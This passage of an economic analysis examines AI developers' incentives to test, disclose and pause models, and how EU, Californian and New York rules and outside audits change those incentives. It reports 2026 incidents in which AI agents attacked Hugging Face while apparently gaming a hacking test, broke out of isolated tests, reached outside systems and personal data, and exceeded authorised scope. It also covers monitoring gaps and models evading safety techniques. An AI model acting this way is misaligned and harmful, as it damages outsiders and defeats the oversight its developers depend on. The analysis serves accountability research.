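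Independent ratings compare companies more broadly, but they rely heavily on what the companies choose to publish. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for tighter control of AI, gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−. It graded seven companies, and none scored above a D for its plans to prevent an existential disaster. These grades predate the incidents of 2026.

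### What the companies study

Companies' published research gives a fuller picture of their priorities than their budgets do. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six US universities. The researchers used an OpenAI model to help identify 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, 383 from the companies and 795 from the universities.

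The companies did not neglect safety overall. Safety and reliability made up about 15% of their papers, compared with 12% of the universities'. These shares assume that the general count leaves out the safety papers, because the published totals add up to 9,439 only if it does. Other researchers also cited the safety papers of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind far more often than those of any of the six universities.

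The companies increasingly focused on work done before a model reaches customers, mainly alignment and testing. Their attention to bias faded, and Strauss and colleagues found that only academics still studied it. Only 4% of the corporate papers covered areas the researchers call high-stakes, including persuasion, misinformation, medical and financial uses, invented facts, and errors in code.

Commercial incentives could explain this pattern. Work before release can improve the product, while a study of harm to existing users could help people who sue the company. Strauss and colleagues argue that companies have "economic and reputational incentives" to play down such risks.

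The universities' record complicates this explanation, because only 6% of their papers dealt with the same high-stakes areas even though they had no chatbot to protect. Strauss and colleagues point to a lack of data, since companies keep the records of conversations and incidents that such studies need. If so, academics have a reason to publish this research but lack the data, which is in the hands of companies with little reason to publish.

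A count of papers can't show whether a company never did a study or did it but didn't publish the result. It also leaves out system cards, in which developers publish much of their testing. Strauss and colleagues belong to a project that promotes disclosure about AI, so it is unsurprising that they recommend more access for outsiders.

The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* reports that in October 2026 Anthropic told prospective investors that the effects of regular use on mental health, cognitive development and social behaviour "are not yet fully understood". In the same document, the company described individual users as a route to larger contracts, because people who like Claude ask their employers to buy it. Anthropic therefore has a stronger commercial reason to increase regular use than to study how it affects people.

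### Who noticed first in 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July, a week after it ended. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking ability.

METR, which investigated afterwards, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. It thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test scored them. Customers complain about the same kind of cheating when a coding agent rewrites their tests, but here it harmed a company that had not asked for the agents' help. Although OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to stop such cheating, that company noticed the attack before OpenAI did.

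OpenAI then reviewed its models' past activity. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that by late October the company had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. The article doesn't give a breakdown of the incidents by severity. But finding so many shows that a company can miss a lot when it isn't looking, or leave a lot unexamined until an incident becomes public.

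One of the government sites involved was a portal for Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people. An OpenAI agent gained access to it in June. Even if OpenAI found the problem unprompted, it did not learn of it until August, and it did not tell the government, which most needed to know, until September.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests that were supposed to be isolated. The earliest breach was in April. The disclosure came two weeks after Hugging Face reported that it had been attacked, which may have prompted Anthropic to look for breaches or disclose them sooner. Anthropic reported a fourth case in September.

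NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* describes four models that reached outside systems in sessions of 10 to 34 hours. The report calls these incidents previously undisclosed, but they are probably the same four. In one, a model obtained someone's personal data. Anthropic blamed an error in setting up tests with an outside partner, said it had told everyone affected, and found no sign that the models had tried to evade human oversight. The 34-hour session suggests that nobody was watching it closely.

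On 20 September, another OpenAI model gained limited access to the internet during training. OpenAI responded much faster than it had in July, when it took a week to discover that its agents were responsible for an attack. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that it resumed work on 1 October, 11 days after its pause began, which means the pause began on the day of the incident. The faster response is what one would expect if OpenAI had improved its monitoring in between, though two incidents are too few to establish a trend.

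GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a check working before release. Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the model's public release, planned for October, because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

Customers would also care about this fault. A business that asks an agent to update one database does not want it changing another, so OpenAI might have lost customers by releasing the model. The company could also still sell GPT-6 Astra, which it had begun rolling out earlier that month. It would be stronger evidence of adequate incentives if a company with nothing else to sell held back a model because of a hidden fault that hurt only people who weren't its customers.

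| Event | When it happened | When the developer acted or spoke | What it suggests about the company's scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | 11–13 July | OpenAI traced it on 20 July | The victim noticed first |
| Access to a Medicare portal | June | OpenAI learned of it in August and told the government in September | It came late, and so did the disclosure |
| Breaches during Anthropic's tests | From April | Anthropic disclosed three on 30 July | The tests themselves caused damage |
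| Internet access during OpenAI's training | 20 September | OpenAI paused work the same day | It was quick to respond, though the safeguard had failed |
| GPT-6.1 Astra exceeding its authority | Before release | OpenAI shelved the release | It worked |

The incidents at Hugging Face and in Anthropic's tests show that a test of hacking ability can itself harm outsiders if the developer fails to isolate it. The first section's formula left out this harm. A company that runs more of these tests without spending more on containment may increase the danger it is trying to measure.

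### The pauses and their price

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI gave two reasons for slowing down in August: the Hugging Face incident, and early evidence that its forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework. The incident was a public embarrassment, but the evidence came from the company's own assessment of Astra before release. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, adds that OpenAI moved resources towards safety.

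The stoppages covered particular kinds of work, and most were short.

| Company | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October |
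| Anthropic | Some hacking tests before release, and riskier training environments | Several weeks in the summer |
| Anthropic | The start of training for a new base model | More than a month |

None of these stoppages took a product off sale. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after the hold on its largest run ended. Stopping research still delays the products that will bring in money later.

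Anthropic's revenue was $16.8bn in the third quarter of 2026, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, which averages $5.6bn a month. If delaying a new model by a month meant that Anthropic earned 5% less for one month than it otherwise would have, it would lose about $280m. It would lose more if customers moved to a rival and stayed there. Anthropic warned investors about both losing revenue and falling behind competitors.

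Anthropic delayed the base model to better protect the model's *weights*, the numbers that make it work, and other intellectual property from theft. Stronger security may well protect the public, since a thief could remove the safeguards and use the model for attacks. But stolen weights would also let someone else sell what Anthropic had paid to build, and Anthropic would bear much of that loss itself. The longest stoppage in the table is therefore little evidence of what Anthropic would give up to protect strangers.

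During its September pause, OpenAI looked for weaknesses in its defences by having teams of agents try to break out of its restricted research environments. The agents succeeded in several ways, and OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it found. It said it had found no easy route to the internet that would have hidden an agent's activity from its monitors.

The search also uncovered a serious flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. OpenAI reported the flaw to Brotli's maintainers, who released updated versions, so other users benefited from a search they had not paid for. OpenAI gained some good publicity and safer software of its own, but this was probably only a small part of the total benefit.

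Since 11 days of concentrated work were enough to find so many weaknesses, a similar search before July would probably have been worthwhile for OpenAI even if it had ignored harm to others. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had to stop training, notify more than 100 organisations, and explain itself in public. It seems to have spent less on checking than was in its own interest, perhaps because it underestimated a danger it hadn't looked for.

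Earlier in 2026, a pilot review by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found further weaknesses, including one that could have left hundreds of an agent's actions unmonitored. OpenAI says it has repaired all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards. On 22 October, three weeks after training resumed, METR and Redwood said they had not verified the repairs.

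### What Anthropic told investors

A company that wants to sell shares to the US public has to file a prospectus describing the risks to its business. Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026 in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement*. It lists 88 risk factors, and according to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, the first is that the company's models have behaved "in unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways".

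Anthropic's IPO filing devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks, or about 28%, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. SpaceX's prospectus devoted 38 of more than 250 pages to them, or about 15% at most. But page counts are a poor measure of concern, because a company is harder to sue over a risk it warned investors about. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, says in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that long lists are common.

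The State of AI, an industry website, points out that the warnings still carry more weight than an essay or an interview, because managers can face legal claims over what they tell investors. Talking about catastrophic risk had for years helped Anthropic stand out as the careful company, but in a prospectus it also means telling investors what could reduce the value of their shares.

Some of Anthropic's warnings to investors closely match the theory. One is that an accident involving any company's advanced AI could damage the whole industry's reputation and lead to "sweeping regulatory responses", which gives companies a reason to care about their rivals' safety. Another, reported in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, is that the rest of the industry may not adopt similar safety measures. Anthropic can't remove that danger by being careful with its own models.

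*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that no insurer, and perhaps not even the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophic AI accident. This raises Shavell's problem of an injurer who can't pay. Anthropic might be unable to pay for the $1tn disaster in the liability example even though the offering valued it at about $1.5tn, because much of that value consists of future profits that investors expect, and a disaster could destroy them.

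Cash would be easier for a court to collect. Anthropic had about $132bn in cash and short-term investments at the end of June and expected about $79bn more from the offering. Together, that $211bn would pay for about a fifth of the harm. Less may be available, because the company has also committed to about $900bn of purchases and leases, mostly for computing power, and those suppliers would have claims too.

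Anthropic's models write much of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research. The company warned that the models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". According to thezvi, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless it automates AI development. If both are right, competition is pushing Anthropic to automate its work in a way that makes its own safety checks less reliable.

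Enforcing its rules could also cost Anthropic money. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service, according to Mint. That would be about $1.7bn to $2.3bn of the $33.2bn it earned in the first nine months. Many of these customers were probably rival developers using Claude's answers to train their own models. Anthropic has a strong reason to stop them even if they endanger no one, so the figure doesn't measure how much revenue it would give up for public safety.

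Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, criticises Anthropic for saying much less about risks to everyone else. This is partly because a prospectus is meant to protect people who buy shares. A harm to others belongs in it only to the extent that it might hurt the company through lawsuits, lost customers or new rules.

Investors were not deterred, and Anthropic raised a record $81.3bn in its IPO (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). It sold the shares at $83 each, above the $70 to $78 it had projected earlier in November (Moran, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, 2026). They closed 17% higher on the first day (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026), although US share indexes were at seven-month lows.

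This is evidence against the fear that investors will punish a company for admitting to breaches and pauses. But the investors may have bought the shares because they trusted Anthropic to handle the risks, thought the risks were exaggerated, or expected most of the harm to fall on other people.

### Why the companies paused

The planned share offerings are an obvious possible motive for disclosure. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had filed a confidential draft of its prospectus. Wehner (2026) reports in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* that OpenAI had done the same by 8 June. Both companies were therefore considering offerings when the July incidents came to light. A company in that position has good reason to disclose an incident and show that it has dealt with it, since investors who discover it later may sue.

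But the offering can't fully explain OpenAI's conduct. Altman postponed it in mid-September, and The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026) reports that he cited safety. About a week later, OpenAI paused its work again. *OpenAI Won't Go Public This Year Amid Rising Fears About AI* (Barmann, 2026) connects the postponement with public alarm about AI, which could also have influenced the pause. OpenAI had only postponed the offering, so it still had future investors to think about.

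Staff have some leverage over these companies. In September 2026, Anthropic had about 5,300 employees, and its revenue over the previous year was $6.6m per employee. If 1% of them resigned and revenue fell in proportion, the company would lose about $350m a year. This is a crude estimate, because much of that revenue would continue without them, but losing a few leading researchers could cost more.

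A reputation for safety also helps a company recruit, but staff can leave if they think the company falls short of it. The State of AI describes Jacob Coxon, a researcher who joined Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety and then resigned. He told the *Wall Street Journal* that the safety work there was sincere but hard to protect when competitors were moving.

The departures from OpenAI in 2024 show the limits of pressure from employees. The company lost about half of one group of safety researchers and two of the best-known critics of its priorities, but did not visibly slow down. Jan Leike and John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, went to Anthropic, so their departures helped the company they thought more careful. The departures also left OpenAI with fewer employees to object. Employees who own shares may be reluctant to press for a pause that could lower the shares' value.

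The founders' convictions are harder to measure. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Someone who believes that has a personal reason to be careful, whatever customers, courts or shareholders want. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that on the day Anthropic's shares began trading, he promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe.

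Anthropic's legal structure would allow him and his co-founders to keep that promise at some cost to shareholders. The company is a public benefit corporation, which must balance profit against the interests of people its conduct affects and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI. Seven co-founders control 50.1% of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters, and a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company can choose most of its directors.

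This protects the founders from investors who want faster growth, but it doesn't require them to slow down. By thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic will not slow its general pace of development unless the rest of the industry does too, and the company plays down its willingness to pay for safety. Companies write prospectuses to attract buyers, so this one may understate what the founders would do. The prospectus is also hard to reconcile with Amodei's promise, especially since the company had earlier that year dropped its written pledge to pause.

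Fear of regulation could also explain the timing of the pauses, which came as government inquiries into the companies multiplied. A company may hope to avoid strict rules by showing that it can restrain itself. But the same fear can delay disclosure. OpenAI knew about an intrusion in August but did not tell the government until September. It may have needed the time to investigate, or it may have been reluctant to give a critic more evidence.

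## How regulation and outside audits change the incentive

AI companies already face some rules they may have hoped to avoid. The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027. By penalising a company for failing to look for a danger, fix it or report it, these laws can change its behaviour even if it doesn't care about the strangers it might harm. A penalty for one of these failures may do little to prevent the others.

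### Making ignorance expensive

In an earlier example, a company saved $3m by not running a $1m test that might have found a fault. If the law requires the test, the company will run it once the expected penalty for skipping it exceeds $3m. A regulator that catches one offender in ten therefore needs a penalty of more than $30m. SB 53 allows at most $1m per violation, which would not be enough here even if California caught every offender.

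The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to test them and to assess and reduce large-scale risks. A voluntary code of practice sets out how to do this, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both signed it, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible, says in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that these developers must also have outside experts test their models and monitor the models themselves after release.

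A duty to check for risks helps only with the risks it covers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) compares the EU code with the Californian and New York laws across four kinds of risk. The EU code fully covers deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by a model, and information security. The state laws fully cover only information security and partly cover the other two. The fourth kind includes emotional dependence on a chatbot, which companies already have little reason to study. The EU code partly covers this kind, and the state laws leave it out.

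Lawyers disagree about when companies' duties under the EU AI Act begin. Some say the Act applies only to models already on the market, so it may not cover tests like the one in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. According to Punto Informatico, a Commission official told reporters that the EU would not apply the rules during testing, but would apply them if a model escaped and affected the EU market. On that reading, a company has a reason to contain its tests, but its duties under the Act begin only when containment fails.

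Even a good risk assessment achieves little if the only person who sees it is a manager who wants to release the model. An *internal audit function* is a team that checks how well a company manages its risks and reports to the board of directors, not to the managers whose work it examines. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, point out that the EU code requires companies to make someone responsible for assuring the board that they handle large-scale risks adequately. The code lets each company choose that person.

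Suppose a manager will lose a $1m bonus if a launch slips by a month. The delay would cost the company $2m but prevent a fault with an expected cost of $5m. If the company would bear the whole $5m, it is better off waiting, but the manager isn't. The manager may not pass on a bad result from a tester who reports to them, whereas an auditor can take it to the board. But if $4.5m of the expected cost would fall on people outside the company, the company would bear only $0.5m, and the board would also prefer to launch. Reporting to the board therefore brings managers' incentives closer to the company's, but it doesn't give the company more reason to prevent harm to others.

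Internal auditors can also miss a fault by checking only the paperwork. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, a credit-reporting company that hackers breached in 2017. It had risk registers and policies for handling incidents, but had left known weaknesses unrepaired. Audits can also go out of date. Developers release a major model roughly every 110 days, so a company that audits its models once a year may release three between audits. Gomez and colleagues suggest annual audits for slow-changing matters such as board oversight, and more frequent ones for the models.

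### What a fine is worth

The European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) puts the maximum fine for inadequate safeguards at €15m or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore €15m only for companies with a turnover of €500m or less.

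For a hypothetical company with a turnover of €50bn, the maximum fine is €1.5bn. The expected fine is lower, because the Commission may not discover the breach or may impose less than the maximum.

| Chance that the Commission finds the breach and fines the company | Expected fine at the ceiling | Expected fine at a tenth of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | €1.5bn | €150m |
| 50% | €750m | €75m |
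| 10% | €150m | €15m |
| 1% | €15m | €1.5m |

In the section on competition, a two-month evaluation cost a company about $130m, mostly because a rival took some of its customers. If the cost here were €130m, a fine at the ceiling would make the evaluation worthwhile if the chance of paying it were above 9%. If the fine were a tenth of the ceiling, the chance would have to be above 87%.

The European Commission can fine a company before anyone has suffered harm. This gives fines an advantage over lawsuits when a harm is too diffuse or hard to trace for victims to sue. But the maximum fine depends on the company's turnover, not on the danger, so it is the same for a fault that could cost society €100bn as for one that could cost €2bn.

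*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can also restrict access to a model. If the hypothetical company made a fifth of its sales in the EU, losing that market for two months would cost it about €1.7bn in revenue, more than the largest possible fine. Its profits would fall by less, but customers might not return.

A large penalty does not make up for a badly designed rule. In Laufer and colleagues' model, a weak safety minimum for deployers led the provider to do less to make the system safe.

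### Reporting an incident

A company that reports an incident helps others guard against it, but may lose customers and face lawsuits. The three sets of rules therefore impose deadlines and penalties.

| Rules | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | €15m or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | $1m per violation |
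| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | $1m for a first violation, $3m for later ones |

The reporting deadline applies only to incidents that the law covers. SB 53 did not cover OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). This is probably because much of the law's definition of a reportable incident depends on death, injury or catastrophic damage, and the attack caused none of these. California's governor had vetoed an earlier, broader bill. Technology industry lobbying then weakened SB 53 before it passed, according to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025).

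Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that in August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed. The hack may have changed the company's mind. OpenAI also had less to lose from a stricter rule by then, because it had already been embarrassed by disclosing a major incident and the rule would bind its rivals too.

The chance of exposure can matter more than the size of the fine. Suppose reporting an incident would cost a company $20m in lost business, while hiding it would cost $30m plus a $1m fine if the truth came out. Fifty employees know about the incident, and each has a separate 1% chance of telling the authorities. The chance that at least one tells them is about 39%, so the expected cost of hiding the incident is about $12m, and the company hides it. If legal protection raises each employee's chance to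 5%, the chance of exposure rises to 92% and the expected cost of hiding rises to about $29m, which makes reporting cheaper.

SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of serious incidents when they report a catastrophic danger. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 had neither provision, so employees there would rely mainly on general labour law.

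Protecting whistleblowers can also lead a company to tell fewer employees about an incident. If only five knew, the chance of exposure would fall to about 23% even with protection, and the company would hide the incident. It would also have fewer people able to fix the problem. This resembles the earlier result that a duty to disclose can discourage testing.

### How an expected audit changes internal work

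Outside auditors can check what a company says without waiting for an employee to come forward. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit, each relying less on the company's word than the one before, and give very rough cost estimates.

| Level of assurance | Typical length | Rough cost | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | Weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Practices that differ from the documents, and anything the company conceals |
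| Moderate | Months | $1m or more | Faults in areas the auditor did not sample, and long-running concealment |
| High | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Very sophisticated deception |
| Very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Unknown ways of evading the checks |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought auditors could already provide limited assurance. They cite METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of its models sabotaging the company's work as an early example. Gomez and colleagues note that METR relied mainly on Anthropic's answers to detailed questions and did not inspect most of the sensitive evidence. Brundage and colleagues recommend moderate assurance as the next goal for the most advanced developers. They considered the highest level of assurance infeasible at the time.

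The prospect of an outside audit can lead a company to test its own model first. In the $1m test example, the company expected to pay $9m if it tested and fixed any fault, and $6m if it didn't test. Suppose an auditor examines the model shortly before launch and has a 50% chance of finding the fault if it exists. By then the repair costs $80m instead of $40m, because the company has to postpone a launch it has already announced. The expected cost of not testing rises to $11m, so the company tests. If the auditor had only a 20% chance of finding the fault, not testing would cost $8m and the company still wouldn't test. In this example, the auditor's chance of finding the fault has to be more than 30% for testing to be the cheaper choice.

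The same audit can replace internal work if a late repair costs no more than an early one. If the repair costs $40m either way, not testing would cost the company at most $8m, even if the auditor caught every fault, so the company would save the $1m cost of testing and leave the search to the auditor. Suppose a company's own team would find a fault 80% of the time and an auditor would find it 50% of the time. If they search independently, at least one will find it 90% of the time. If managers cut their own team because the auditor is coming, the chance of finding it drops to 50%.

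If an auditor only confirms that a company ran a list of tests, the company has a reason to run those tests and no others. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own methods and to keep their test questions from the company, which might otherwise train its models to pass. They also warn that an auditor may examine a company's best-known product correctly and miss a more dangerous model that only its staff use. They therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including how it uses its chips and who decides on releases.

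Illinois's SB 315 will require annual audits from 2028. Until then, much depends on voluntary promises such as the White House accord, which the leaders of six technology companies signed with President Trump in September 2026. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* describes the accord as a statement of principles that commits the companies to "robust internal controls". The Associated Press reported that it also provides for an outside auditor and a board committee. Nobody can enforce the accord in court, so a company that breaks it risks only its reputation and perhaps stricter rules later.

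### Who pays the auditor

Enron, an American energy company, hid large debts from its investors and went bankrupt in December 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved its accounts. In 2000, Andersen earned $25m from auditing Enron and another $27m from other work for the company. An honest report could therefore have cost Andersen far more than the audit fee. Andersen collapsed in 2002.

Even an honest auditor can be influenced by the risk of losing a client. Suppose an AI auditor expects $10m in future profit from a client, and a harsh report would raise the chance of losing that client by 30 percentage points. The harsh report then has an expected cost to the auditor of $3m. If a softer report carries a 5% chance of a scandal that would cost the auditor $20m, its expected cost is only $1m. A public body could remove the $3m cost by assigning the auditor and paying it from a levy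 on the industry.

Brundage and colleagues attribute such failures to auditors who earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. This does not quite fit Enron, whose fees were less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue. Other industries often consider an auditor's independence threatened when one client provides 10% or 15% of its fees, a threshold Enron would not have reached. But Enron was a very important client for Andersen's Houston office, where the people doing the work were. A limit on what one client pays an audit firm should therefore also account for how much the team and the partner in charge depend on that client.

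After Enron, the United States restricted what else auditors can sell to their clients and created a public board to oversee them. Brundage and colleagues want a similar board for AI, waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors, and research into ways to pay auditors without using the audited company's money. They acknowledge that conflict-of-interest rules could exclude many of the few qualified people, who often own shares in AI companies. Brundage and some of his co-authors also have a stake in auditing, because he works for AVERI, an organisation that promotes such audits, and they work for organisations that assess AI systems.

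### Expertise, company size and delay

Besiroglu and colleagues doubted that regulators understand AI well enough to write and enforce safety rules. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its new powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). That is about one for each of the more than 30 companies the Commission had sent questions to by October. The Commission also consults a panel of scientists, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. Brundage and colleagues propose that private auditors do most of the technical work while governments set standards and punish negligent auditors. Governments would then need fewer experts, but still enough to recognise a bad audit.

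Compliance costs can also favour large companies. A $1m audit would take 2% of annual revenue at a company earning $50m, but only 0.002% at one earning $50bn. Lawmakers can exempt small companies, as SB 53 does by applying its main duties only to developers with more than $500m in annual revenue. But a small company can also build a dangerous model, so it makes more sense to exempt small companies from paperwork than from testing.

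Regulation and audits may also delay useful products. Suppose a model would bring its users $50m in benefits each month and carries an expected harm of $100m. For society to break even, an audit that delayed the model by two months would have to remove all of the expected harm, and one that delayed it by half a month would have to remove a quarter, before counting the cost of the audit itself. The EU has postponed its requirements for high-risk uses of AI, such as recruitment, until December 2027 or later because, according to Legal 500, the technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time.

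Brundage and colleagues argue that audits can speed up adoption, because a hospital or insurer may buy a model only after someone independent has checked it. Audits would also help customers tell safe products from risky ones, which would strengthen the market reward for safety. They would do less for third parties, whose safety the customer is not paying for.

### Whether self-evaluation can work at all

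*The Watchtower Imperative* argues that a developer's own evaluations cannot ensure safety because the developer wants to launch the product, its testers are mostly technically skilled adults who overlook how a child or an older person would use it, and testing before release misses harms that build up over months. On the last point, it reports that only 9% of AI-based health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration have a plan for monitoring after release.

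A developer could address two of these problems by hiring psychologists and geriatricians and by monitoring its products for longer. The 9% figure shows that few companies plan to monitor, but it doesn't show that the others are unable to. A developer would find it harder to remove its own wish to launch. But OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests, so a developer can sometimes find a reason to delay a launch and act on it.

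*The Watchtower Imperative* points to aviation, medicines and company accounts as precedents for outside oversight. In all three, the company still does much of the work. Drug makers, for example, run their own trials, and a regulator reviews the results. These precedents support adding outside scrutiny to a company's own checks, not replacing those checks. Brundage and colleagues warn against relying too heavily on a company's own checks, citing regulators who let Boeing certify too much of its own work before the 737 MAX crashes.

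Some people outside AI companies have the skill to examine the companies' models, although one view is that only the developer has the skill and access to do so. British and American government institutes have tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. At the end of 2025, most outside evaluators could do little more than send a model questions and read its answers, according to Brundage and colleagues, but a developer can grant more access, and a law can require it to.

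Outside audits also carry risks. According to Punto Informatico, Virkkunen listed independent evaluators, as well as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, among the organisations that had lost control of AI agents. An auditor that tests a model's hacking ability needs to contain the model as carefully as the developer does, and giving more people access to a model's weights creates more opportunities for theft.

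### Enforcement to December 2026

The Commission began by sending questions to AI companies. By 9 October it had written to more than 30 of them about safety and copyright, and Virkkunen named OpenAI and Anthropic among them, Rhein-Zeitung reported. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treated the incidents as the first test of the Act, and Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, described an investigation of the two companies. But in November Virkkunen still spoke of investigations as something the Commission could start. The "investigation" in the October reports seems to have consisted of requests for information.

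On 6 November the Commission asked both companies how many incidents had occurred and which had happened in Europe. Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. ECO reports that she also said companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. Companies can't report incidents they don't know about, so the reporting requirement depends on the requirement to look for them.

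On 30 September, an official of the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, confirmed to Reuters an inquiry into OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. The same day, the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced that the state had formally demanded information from OpenAI.

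California sued OpenAI on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the state accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and breaking a law against unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable", arguing that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. It also says OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions about other incidents. OpenAI has called the attack a warning shot and promised stronger safeguards. If a court agrees that OpenAI should have foreseen the attack, other developers will have more reason to examine their own test environments, because ignorance will be a weaker defence.

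*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report on SB 53, argues that California must make sure companies give the government enough information about serious incidents. It presents the law as a way to gather evidence for later rules by letting companies design their own safeguards and the state check their claims.

On 2 December, the EU began to apply a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. Companies that break it face fines of up to €35m or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The ban protects people who are often not customers, and it does not depend on a developer deciding that testing is worth the cost. The Commission again began by requesting information, this time from Google, Apple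 and Meta about apps on their services that make such images.

None of these actions shows whether AI companies now test more, fix more faults or wait longer before a release. To find out, researchers would need comparable records of each company's work before and after the rules took effect. Even then, they would struggle to separate the effect of the EU's power to fine from the effect of the Hugging Face attack, which happened three weeks earlier.
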